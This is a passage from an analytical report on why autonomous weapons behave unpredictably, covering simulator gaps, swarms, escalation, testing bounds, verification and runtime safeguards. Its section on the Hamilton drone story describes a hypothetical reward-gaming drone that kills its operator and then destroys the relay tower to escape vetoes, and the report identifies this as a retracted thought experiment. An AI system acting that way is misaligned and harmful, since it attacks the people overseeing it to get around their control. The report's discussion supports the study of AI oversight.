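The researchers first tried to correct only the final approach, but this failed because the way the robot avoided walls earlier in the flight determined the angle at which it reached the window. They then went through the tree one part at a time, relaxing the threshold for detecting a window, reducing the distance at which the robot avoided walls from about 4 metres to 2.5, and widening its turns. Much of the repair made the real robot fly more like the simulated one.

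After these changes, the evolved tree succeeded in 14 of 26 flights and the hand-designed one in 12 of another 26. The difference is too small to show that the evolved tree was better. A person controlled the robot's height throughout, because the trees handled only steering.

The hand-designed tree lost about as much performance as the evolved one, so the gap affects any behaviour that developers tune in a simulator, whether by hand or by evolution. The evolved tree had also adapted to its training rooms in a way its score did not reveal. Scheper and colleagues suspect that it had evolved to fly through windows in square rooms, since circling at a fixed distance from the walls lines the robot up with the window only if the window is in the middle of a wall.

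These percentages are a poor guide to how much a fighter's performance would drop. The Delft team used a rough flight model, made for an older version of the robot and based partly on its designers' intuition. Engineers have far better models of how a fighter flies, and the X-62A and Gripen flights showed that software agents can control real aircraft. But engineers have much less reliable models of an enemy's missiles, jamming and tactics, because they can't test most of these in advance.

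This kind of repair may also be harder to make in a neural network. The researchers could correct the evolved tree in three flights of about three minutes because they could see what each of its eight nodes did. The hand-designed tree, which had more nodes, took eight flights. A neural network with many thousands of parameters usually has no single number that a person could change to make it avoid walls sooner, so its developers would probably have to retrain it.

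### The drone that did not kill its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London a story that spread widely, about a military drone that turned on its own side through specification gaming. In his account, which Verdict quotes, a simulated drone earned points for destroying threats, but its human operator sometimes told it not to, so it killed the operator. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* recounts that, in Hamilton's story, the trainers then took away points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to reach it.

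None of this happened, even in a simulator. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces a notice that the Society added to its website on 2 June. In it, the Society said that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment", and an Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had conducted any such simulation.

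Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible. As a thought experiment, it follows the same pattern as the interceptor, with a repair that closes one loophole and leaves another open. But the designers would have to build a simulator where the drone could attack the operator and the tower, and where doing so stopped the vetoes. The drone would also have to make such attacks during training and receive more reward as a result.

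The drone's incentive to silence its operator also depends on the scoring rule. If the drone earns points for every threat it destroys unless somebody objects, silencing the operator raises its score. If it earns points only for strikes the operator has approved, it has no such incentive unless the policy can fake an approval. The published air-combat simulations described above include no human operator. Someone could build a simulator that produces the behaviour in the story, but the story is not evidence that anyone has done so.

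### Gaak

Gaak was a real robot, and it did get out of a building. In 2002 it was one of twelve robots in a "survival of the fittest" exhibit at the Magna science centre in Rotherham, England, where visitors watched the robots hunt and evade one another. The Independent had reported earlier that no one knew precisely how the robots would evolve.

A 2016 article on OxPol, a University of Oxford politics blog, retells the story of the robot Gaak. In its version, Gaak escapes from a "gladiatorial experiment", finds a gap in a barrier and crosses a car park to the M1 motorway. The article draws from this "a simple fact about learning machines: they are unpredictable", and applies it to weapons that learn.

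Reports from the time describe a shorter journey. According to Higgens (2002), in *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition*, Gaak was in a small makeshift paddock that day, not in the arena. Noel Sharkey, the professor in charge, left it alone for fifteen minutes. It got out of the paddock, went down an access slope and through the front door, and reached the main entrance of the car park, where a visitor nearly ran it over. According to a press digest from the same week, in Times Higher Education's *Businesses set to determine college courses*, someone found it before it reached the M1. The motorway may have entered the story through that remark.

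The reports also differ on how Gaak left the paddock. Higgens writes that it forced its way out, while Times Higher Education reports that it crept along a barrier until it found a gap. Sharkey said the robot's ability to find its way out had surprised everyone, and that it would take time to work out how it had done so.

Neither report gives evidence that Gaak had learned to escape, or that its training rewarded leaving. A robot that keeps moving and follows any barrier it touches will eventually find a gap if there is one, and then needs only an open door to get out. To show that learning made the difference, Sharkey's team would have had to test whether an untrained robot also escaped from the same paddock.

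## What happens when a learning weapon faces opponents, other machines and change?

Even if developers fixed every flaw in a weapon's score and simulator and understood each of its parts, they couldn't predict how a fight would go. The outcome also depends on an enemy trying to outguess the weapon, the other machines it meets, and what has changed since its last test.

### An enemy who chooses the cases

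In war, the enemy influences which cases a classifier has to handle. Suppose a munition's classifier detects every missile launcher except those parked under trees, which made up 3 per cent of the launchers in its test. If enemy crews notice that launchers under trees survive, they will park all their launchers there, and the miss rate will rise to 100 per cent.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that a weapon, unlike a nuclear power plant, has an enemy who wants it to fail. He uses the term "behavioral hacking" for exploiting a system's predictable behaviour. This requires no access to the software. An enemy who has watched enough engagements may learn that a drone always breaks off to the same side, and can wait for it there.

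### Evading left or right

Suppose an aircraft must evade to the left or the right, and the enemy can guard only one side. The aircraft's chance of escape is:

| | Enemy guards left | Enemy guards right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft goes left | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Aircraft goes right | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the aircraft always goes left, an enemy who notices will guard the left, and the chance of escape is 0.2. Always going right also guarantees only 0.2.

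Now suppose the aircraft goes left with probability p, and the enemy can't see the random draw. The chance of escape is

- 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.4p if the enemy guards left
- 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p if the enemy guards right

The first falls and the second rises as p increases, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. Both are 0.44 at p = 0.4, so going left 40 per cent of the time guarantees 0.44, more than twice what either fixed choice guarantees.

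The aircraft goes right more often even though left is the better way out when nobody guards it. The enemy can work this out too, and its best plan is to guard the left 60 per cent of the time.

In this case, randomness makes each move harder for the commander to predict but the overall result easier. Over 100 evasions, the commander can expect the aircraft to go left about 40 times and escape about 44 times. The commander can predict the number of escapes without knowing what the enemy will do, because at p = 0.4 the chance of escape is the same whichever side the enemy guards.

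A policy may learn such a mixture in self-play without anyone programming it in, because an opponent can exploit any fixed pattern. Developers have to decide whether to keep the random draw when they freeze the policy. If they make the policy always take its most probable action, this aircraft will go right every time, and its guarantee will drop back to 0.2.

### "Unpredictable by design"

In *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons, Jones (2021) claims that autonomous weapons are "unpredictable by design" so that they can stay ahead of enemy systems. The evasion game supports the idea that unpredictability helps against an opponent. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) more cautiously suggests that a commander presumably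 wouldn't want friendly weapons to act too predictably if that helped the enemy counter them.

The claim is too broad as a statement about autonomous weapons in general. Jones names no weapon that uses deliberate randomness, and many would gain little from it. A ship's gun, for example, doesn't need to be unpredictable to hit an incoming missile.

A weapon can also be unpredictable in only one respect. The aircraft randomises its turns, but its designers could still fix which targets it may attack, and where and when. A weapon can be more predictable to its own side than to the enemy. A program could choose the random sequence of turns before take-off and give the commander a copy, although the enemy might then steal that copy.

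The campaigners' worry is much stronger if the randomness extends to the critical functions. A weapon that varied its choice of target to confuse the enemy would also make it harder for its own commander to know who was in danger.

### Swarms

Drones in a swarm coordinate without a central controller. In the textbook version, each drone keeps a minimum distance from its neighbours, matches their average heading and steers towards the middle of the group. The drones then fly and turn together as a flock, although no rule specifies how the flock as a whole should move.

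Small changes in individual rules can have large effects on the group. Suppose ten drones are searching an area, and each joins an attack once a certain number of others, its threshold, have joined. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The drone with threshold 0 attacks on its own sensor reading. The drone with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the drone with threshold 2, and so on until all ten attack.

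If the second drone's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first drone still attacks, but every other drone needs at least two attackers before it joins, so none does. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of attackers has fallen from ten to one. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same arithmetic in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a nearly identical one doesn't.

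All ten rules are short and deterministic, but testing the drones one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference. In a real swarm, a lost radio message could have the same effect as the changed threshold.

If the drones run the same software, they share its faults. Requiring several of them to agree on a target is then a weak safeguard because they can all make the same mistake, much as with the three pictures of one farm vehicle. Scharre worries that many weapons of the same type could fail at once and do far more damage than one operator's mistake.

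Claims about how large armed swarms would behave in war still rest mostly on expectation and simulation. Burgess Laird's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020) describes an expectation that hundreds or even thousands of cheap vehicles will fight together. RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work on defence, has also modelled fully autonomous swarms that share data over a network, according to The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*.

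### When two automated sides meet

A swarm's owner can test its members together, but opposing systems may interact for the first time in a crisis.

Suppose each side's software answers an attack in proportion to its size. Side A multiplies what it receives by a, and side B by b, so one full exchange multiplies the size of the attacks by a × b. If a is 1.3 and b is 0.7, the product is 0.91, and after 20 exchanges the attacks have shrunk to about 15 per cent of their original size. If b is 0.9 instead, the product is 1.17, and after 20 exchanges the attacks are about 23 times their original size.

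In both cases side B hits back with less than it received, so its developers could truthfully call it restrained. But they can't tell from their own code whether the fighting will grow or die down, because that also depends on a, which side A is unlikely to disclose. Governments have almost three weeks to step in if there is one exchange a day, and 20 seconds if there is one a second.

Real forces run out of missiles and don't respond by a fixed factor, so this shows only how escalation could happen. Laird describes a less mechanical route, in which one side reduces its attacks to signal that it wants to negotiate. The other side's weapons, programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity, might respond to the lull by attacking harder. Both sides' weapons would be working as designed. CNAS (2021), the think tank that published Scharre's report, likewise warns that AI systems could cause problems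 for international stability even when they function properly.

### The stock-market comparison

The best-known real case of machines interacting badly comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. According to the official explanation, which Scharre recounts, an automated program completed a large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale, and prices fell rapidly.

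Others have disputed this account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and a regulator said his conduct was at least significantly responsible for one of the conditions behind the crash. Independent research points to a combination of causes. Scharre thinks automated trading at least made the crash worse, and that unexpected interactions between the programs may have been part of the reason.

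Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too fast. More than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. CNAS (2018) warns of a "flash war" because battlefields have no such protection, and Scharre adds that nobody in a war can call a "time out" for both sides.

The comparison has limits because a trading program can act again almost instantly, whereas a missile takes time to arrive and the launcher eventually runs out of missiles. This makes a flash war less plausible between warships than between systems that jam or hack each other, for example. Each side can also build in its own circuit breaker, such as requiring a person's approval after the second shot. Scharre recommends fail-safes of this kind, though a side that pauses may fear that the other won't pause.

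*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that faster machines could leave less time for the sustained thinking that makes countries back away from nuclear war, but that autonomous systems could also give countries more time and make military communications more resilient. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that common fears about military AI in general either don't fit the technology of the time or ignore that armed forces use weapons as one part of a larger process. It rates the real risk as low. That argument is strongest where people still approve each attack, and it weakens as software takes over more of the process.

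### RAND's wargame

RAND used a wargame to study these problems in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Yuna Wong, the lead author, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominated its region, while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed could cause a conflict to escalate just as quickly.

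They had speculated that the robots might destroy only each other and nobody would care much. But the game escalated until people died, which Wong says "really raised the temperature". She also says the machines escalated in ways the humans didn't expect and couldn't manage.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, a bit like a driver in a game of chicken who takes both hands off the wheel. The game suggested that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones needn't look like a weaker commitment to an ally. RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signs that the other side wants to de-escalate.

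Wargames do not use real autonomous weapons, so their designers have to decide how the imagined ones behave. In another RAND project, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues changed the rules and engagement statistics of a commercial tabletop game to represent autonomous vehicles. If designers assume that such a vehicle hits 70 per cent of its targets, the game can show how players use it, but not whether that figure is right.

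The strength of a wargame's evidence also depends on how many times it is run. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes exploratory wargames from analytic ones, which control the variables and run many times to test a hypothesis. RAND calls its report exploratory and recommends gaming further scenarios. RAND's result is evidence that people who know about the danger can still lose control of events in a plausible scenario. It doesn't show how likely this is in a real crisis, or that the same players would have avoided it with slower weapons.

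Jones quotes the finding about speed correctly but leaves out that the study was exploratory. Laird's warnings aren't independent support for the finding, since he co-wrote the wargame report. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (July 2026) still described the effect of uncrewed systems on leaders' readiness to use lethal force as unclear.

Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes another game, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, in which American and Chinese forces with many uncrewed vessels and aircraft met in the South China Sea. The participants concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed systems even if China doesn't. Tom Shugart, who convened the game, argued that this would at least keep American systems from adding to the confusion. The same drone might therefore need to be predictable to a Chinese captain in peacetime but unpredictable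 once a war begins.

### Normal accidents

Interactions can also cause trouble inside a single system. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure quickly causes the next.

His leading example is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. Then a second valve stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes.

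Scharre sees the same pattern in the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a Patriot misidentified a British Tornado as a missile, the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft failed, and the operator approved the shot. On 2 April another Patriot tracked a ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. Its operator made the system ready, apparently without realising that in its current mode this would make it fire, and the missile it launched hit a nearby American F/A-18.

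The invasion involved sixty Patriot batteries and 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft, so there may have been millions of occasions when a Patriot could have mistaken a friendly aircraft for a threat. If the chance of a fatal mistake were one in a million each time, two million occasions would produce two fatal mistakes on average, and the probability of at least one would be about 86 per cent.

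UNIDIR contrasts Perrow's theory with the more optimistic "high reliability" theory, which holds that well-run organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, can operate hazardous technology extremely safely. UNIDIR doubts that this applies to weapons operating largely outside human oversight, because a crew can't correct problems it can't see. It also warns that adding backup systems can cause accidents, because each backup introduces new interactions.

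*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that both theories start their explanations too late. It traces military software accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns, to decisions that contractors and procurement officials made years before, with little input from the people who would use the system. An Army engineering psychologist recalled of one early Patriot interface that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings", but the Army fielded it because it had already spent the money.

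This objection seems right about many accidents, and Scharre himself notes that the Army later corrected the problems behind the Patriot shootdowns. But the bad decision is easier to identify after the accident, and *Machine Failing* accepts that even closely involved operators can't anticipate every situation. Perrow's theory has a different weakness as a guide to weapons, which is that it predicts accidents will happen eventually but not how often, and a commander would want to know that.

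### A weapon that changes

A program's behaviour can change over time even if nobody alters it and it learns nothing. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that struck an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* explains that a timing error made the system's tracking less precise the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect operators to leave the computer on so long.

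That is a strong argument for frequent updates. *Machine Failing* also argues that developing software in short cycles, with users involved throughout, reduces the risk of accidents, and cites software upgrades during the 2021 Kabul airlift as support. But updates make past experience less useful. Suppose a weapon has a fault that appears, on average, once in 100 missions. Over 300 missions with the same software, users have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If developers replace the software every 30 missions, the chance of seeing such a fault in any one version falls to 26 per cent.

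Experience with the old version of a weapon is still partly useful if the new one is similar. When hand-written rules are changed, an engineer can often see which situations the change affects. Retraining a neural network on pictures of snow, however, may change parameters throughout the network, which may also change how it scores vehicles on sand. Operators may then rely on habits that no longer suit the weapon, because it looks the same and has the same name.

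With on-line learning, the weapon changes even when nobody releases a new version. Two copies that left the factory identical may behave differently after a week in different places, so one crew's experience may mislead another. The enemy can also influence what the weapon learns. If the enemy sends harmless lorries down a road for several days, the weapon may learn to ignore that road, and the enemy could then use a lorry to move a launcher along it.

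No public account discussed here describes a fielded weapon that learns during use, though one could exist in secret. ALPHA adjusted its firing range during a mission, but only in a simulator. The makers of the Kargu-2 advertised on-board machine learning, but the phrase can mean that the drone runs a classifier trained earlier.

Retraining between missions is much more plausible. The American directive requires tests of whether developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy on new data, and the war in Ukraine supplies new footage every day. However, this requirement doesn't show that anyone has retrained a weapon. Nick Brown mentions thousands of hours of training footage in his account of the Hornet drone, but doesn't say whether its developers retrain the software between missions.

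## Can testing, verification or explanation make the behaviour predictable?

Developers can test a weapon more, prove that its software has certain properties, build in limits that its learned part cannot override, or make its workings easier to understand. Each of these reduces some uncertainty about the weapon, but usually not about which action it will take next.

### What a clean test record shows

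Suppose a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p, statisticians commonly look for the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

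p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on a weapon's failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate could still be higher, but then the chance of seeing no failures in those trials would have been less than 5 per cent. If the weapon fails once, the testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same bound.

AI combat agents have had too few flight tests to show that they rarely fail. Centaur made three flights in the Gripen E. Even if all three had gone perfectly, the results would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For the X-62A's 27 intercepts, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 10 per cent. Nobody flew these tests to measure a failure rate, but their small number limits what anyone can infer from them. To support a rate below one in a million, testers would need about three million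 trials without a failure.

A simulator can run three million trials, but the bound then applies to the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate in the real world. The trials also have to be independent. If a deterministic policy starts 3,000 times from the same position against the same deterministic opponent, every run gives the same result, so the runs count as only one trial.

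They also have to decide what counts as a failure. UNIDIR calls it a failure when a weapon doesn't perform as intended, and an accident when that failure causes unintended harm to people. A munition that finds no target and crashes in a field has failed, but it hasn't caused an accident unless it hits something like a bus with people on board. A single failure rate that mixes the two is a poor measure of the danger to civilians.

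### Why nobody can sample a war in advance

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the conditions of use. If 30 of the 3,000 trials took place in snow, the bound for snow alone is about 1 in 10. An army that then fights in snow effectively has only 30 relevant trials, although the test report still lists 3,000.

Testers could run more trials in snow, but they could not cover every combination of conditions. With 20 conditions, such as weather, terrain and type of jamming, and only three values for each, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. At one trial a minute, running each of them once would take more than 6,000 years. An autonomous system's possible decisions also grow exponentially in number and cannot be searched exhaustively, according to a Department of Defense testing strategy that Ernest and Cohen quote.

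A tester can't pick a random sample of the engagements in a future war, because nobody has a list of them. Large populations can normally be sampled when their members already exist and can be picked at random, which is how a pollster estimates the views of 50 million voters from a few thousand. The enemy will also choose many of the engagements after seeing how the weapon behaves. Ernest and Cohen let people fly against ALPHA after training partly because they expected human pilots to try very inefficient or even suicidal manoeuvres just to confuse it, quite unlike anything its training opponents did.

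Testing works much better for weapons with a narrow job. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that such weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of behaviours, and gives the close-in guns on warships as an example. Fast objects approaching a ship over open sea vary less than vehicles on a road, so a test can cover a larger share of the situations in which the gun will be used. She also says that the threshold for "predictable enough" is probably subjective and depends on military objectives. Even if a test supports a rate of 1 in 1,000, it can't settle whether that rate is acceptable.

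### Checking ALPHA's rules by logic

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification serves its purpose. Formal verification uses mathematical proof. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) points out that a test checks one input, while a proof covers every input in a stated region.

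Ernest and Cohen proposed a way to verify ALPHA, a controller for simulated air combat that was tuned by evolutionary search. They would translate ALPHA's fuzzy rules into first-order logic, with each degree of truth expressed as a bounded range. A program called a model checker would then test the translated rules against properties defined by people, for all possible initial conditions at once.

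In a made-up example, the controller fires if the average of two numbers is at least 0.6. The first is the degree to which an aircraft counts as "near", which is 1 − d/40 at a distance of d kilometres, or 0 beyond 40 kilometres. The second is the launch computer's confidence c, which lies between 0 and 1.

To prove that the controller never fires at more than 40 kilometres, the checker looks for a counterexample, meaning values of d and c that break this rule. Beyond 40 kilometres "near" is 0, so the average is at most 0.5, which is too low to fire, and no counterexample exists. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no number of tests could do.

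If the property is "never fires at more than 30 kilometres", the checker finds a counterexample at 31 kilometres. There "near" is 0.225, so with full confidence the average is about 0.61, and the controller fires. The developers can correct the rule before anyone uses it in flight.

The proof about 40 kilometres has limits too. Under the rule, the controller would fire at an airliner 10 kilometres away, and the proof would still be correct because the property includes no condition about airliners. The proof also applies to the distance reading, not the actual distance. If a faulty radar gives 30 kilometres for an aircraft that is 45 kilometres away, the controller may fire without contradicting the proof.

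Ernest and Cohen say they had developed the method, but they give no example of a property they proved for ALPHA. The proposal still undermines the idea that evolved behaviour has to be opaque, because the check works the same way whether a person or a search chose the number 40. However, ALPHA adjusts some of its behaviour during a mission, so someone would have to prove the property for every setting it could reach or repeat the proof after each change.

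### How far proofs about neural networks reach

Verifying a neural network is harder because its numbers pass through many layers. Most current tools calculate limits on what each layer can output, and these limits can be too loose. In a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results together. The output is 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. But each intermediate result also lies between −2 and 2, so a tool that treats them as unrelated calculates limits of −4 and 4 for the output.

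The property "the output never exceeds 3" is true, but this tool's rough calculation can't confirm it over the full input ranges. The tool can split each input's range at zero, which gives four smaller regions. The same calculation then gives an upper limit of 3 or less in every region, which proves the property.

Splitting soon takes a lot of computation. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 regions, but doing the same for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture gives so many regions that the count has 925 digits. Good tools split far more selectively. But for networks built from the max(0, ·) function, the problem is NP-complete, so tools that always give a definite answer may need exponentially more time as the network grows. Memory is also a limit for large networks.

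An annual competition gives a fair picture of what these tools can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the networks that researchers proposed as problems for the tools, including these:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controllers for simple tasks | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set limits |
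| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Ten properties of the advice, over ranges of the aircraft's state |
| Recognition of indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | The label stays the same if the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change |

The properties cover a large part of what the small networks could meet, but for the large networks they cover only images almost identical to a given one. A drone moves many metres while it looks at a vehicle, so a proof that covers a hundredth of a millimetre doesn't help its operator much. The table lists only the tasks, and the tools did not solve every problem.

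Nobody can yet write "the object is a tank" as a formula about pixels, so researchers instead take a picture with a known label and try to prove that the classifier will give the same label after small changes to the picture. A classifier that has learned to recognise launchers by the sand around them might pass this check on every picture in the collection.

Proofs are also easier for networks that developers trained with proof in mind, but those networks are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one such network, which sorts small pictures into ten kinds of object, labelled 84 per cent of them correctly. When each pixel's brightness could change by up to 2 of 255 steps, its label was both correct and provably stable for only 66 per cent. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network trained to withstand them labelled 57 per cent correctly, and its label was both correct and provably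 stable for 35 per cent. Across six networks, the competition's leading tool could not determine whether the label was stable in 2,994 of 60,000 cases, after 1,000 seconds on each.

The tools themselves make mistakes. In the main part of the competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked the required counterexample, including one from the winner. The teams had good reason to be careful, since a wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10.

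Another difficulty is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas processors round their results. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight team saw tiny numerical differences turn wins into losses. Researchers can verify the program with its rounding included, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts networks of 64 to 512 neurons at the upper limit of what such tools can handle. The tools would therefore cover some small control policies, but not a modern image classifier.

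A weapon also has sensors, tracking software and often several networks that pass data to one another. Complete verification of realistic learned systems of this kind "remains out of reach", according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which recommends adding safeguards that act while the system is running.

### A simple controller that can take over

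The best-known safeguard of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a learned policy, normally runs the system. A simple safe controller is the backup, and a monitor determines when to switch to it.

For example, suppose an aircraft must never go below 500 metres. If it is diving at v metres per second and the safe controller can pull it up with an acceleration of a, it loses v²/(2a) metres before it levels out. The monitor therefore has to switch when the height h falls to

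h = 500 + v²/(2a)

plus a margin for the time between checks. At 100 metres per second, with an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses 250 metres, so the monitor must take over at 750. At 200 metres per second it must take over at 1,500.

If the measurements and the flight model are right, the aircraft stays above 500 metres whatever the learned policy outputs, because the calculation does not depend on what the policy does or why. This guarantee does not make the aircraft's behaviour above the switching height any more predictable.

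The better the safe controller, the more freedom the learned one gets. If the safe controller could manage only 5 metres per second squared, it would need 1,000 metres to pull out of the slower dive, and the monitor would have to interrupt at 1,500 metres instead of 750. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this restriction in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by letting the system choose among several safe controllers to suit the circumstances. Their design for mobile robots stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

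A second copy of the learned policy would be a poor choice for the safe controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that redundant computers can share the same design faults, which is why Simplex pairs two different kinds of controller.

The monitor also needs information about the system's state. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) addresses how to keep a safety guarantee independent of whatever produces the actions when the system can observe only part of its situation. A simple program can check an altimeter reading against a height limit, but no sensor directly measures whether someone is a civilian. A monitor meant to block attacks on civilians would therefore need its own classifier to recognise them, with the same weaknesses as the one it checks.

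### Limits on area, time and target

The same idea can apply to a whole mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system for civilian cars that checks whether a high-level command would take the car into a restricted region or use up too much of its remaining budget. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may attack are similar.

Suppose a munition with one warhead is limited to attacking inside an area of 4 square kilometres and disarms after 20 minutes. If these limits work, it can make at most one strike, within that area and time. If the area contains one launcher and three farm vehicles, nobody can be certain which one it will hit, but a commander can look at the area beforehand and judge whether the worst of the four outcomes would be acceptable. If the area were 100 square kilometres and the time limit six hours, there might be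 hundreds of possible outcomes, and many of the vehicles would arrive after the commander had looked.

Limits on where and when a weapon may attack help only if the weapon stays within them. Enemy jamming can make its position readings wrong, so it might attack outside the permitted area while its readings show it inside. A clock is much harder to disrupt, so time limits are easier to enforce than area limits.

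Limits on target type are weaker still if they depend on the classifier. The rule "attack only missile launchers" adds nothing if the weapon applies it by checking whether its classifier has labelled the target a missile launcher. The limit is more useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence, such as a radar emission, although the weapon may then miss launchers whose radars are off.

American warships already use limits that people set in advance. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how, before a ship deploys, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the coming mission and prepares packages of settings for the Aegis combat system's automated behaviour, which the captain can then activate. The crew decides which kinds of automatic response would be tolerable where the ship is going, so it doesn't have to predict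 each engagement.

### Do explanations help people foresee errors?

An explanation method is meant to show why a system produced an output, for instance by marking the parts of a picture that most affected its label. If it marked the sand around a launcher, a developer might well foresee that the system would mistake lorries in a desert for launchers. Explanation is most useful in cases like this, because the developer learns about a class of errors before any of them happens.

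Explaining single actions during a fight is less promising. ALPHA could update its decisions every 6.5 milliseconds, while Ernest and Cohen put human visual reaction time at 150 to 300 milliseconds. At that rate, ALPHA would make 23 to 46 decisions before a pilot could react to an explanation of the first.

Feldman and colleagues expect that people will be able to analyse only in hindsight most lethal actions by such fast systems. They want weapons to keep a record that links inputs to actions, so that investigators can work out what happened and developers can retrain the system. They doubt that machines will ever truly explain their actions.

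Their paper presents an argument but no experiment. To test whether explanations make a classifier predictable, researchers could show one group of operators its explanations and another group only its labels, then ask both groups to predict its labels on new pictures. The important measure would be how many of the classifier's errors each group foresaw. Without such a result for a particular weapon, the claim that explanations make it predictable is untested.

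The Delft experiment with the flapping-wing robot provides a little indirect evidence on whether understanding a system makes it easier to predict, though it involved only one small, unarmed robot. Being able to read both behaviour trees helped the researchers repair them after the first failures, but did not help them foresee those failures.

An explanation can also be accurate most of the time and miss the cases that matter. Suppose someone explains a classifier by saying that it labels vehicles as launchers if they have a long tube on top, and this explanation matches 970 of 1,000 labels. If the other 30 are buses under trees that the classifier also labels as launchers, an operator who relies on the explanation will expect those buses to be safe.

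### Does the halting problem make prediction impossible?

Some people argue that a theorem about computers makes it impossible to make such weapons predictable, however much effort is spent. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) gives the most careful version of this argument. It rests on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever.

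No program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose one could, and call it H. Someone could then write a program D that takes the code of any program P and uses H to check whether P stops when given its own code as input. D runs for ever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When D is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H's answer is wrong in either case, so H can't exist.

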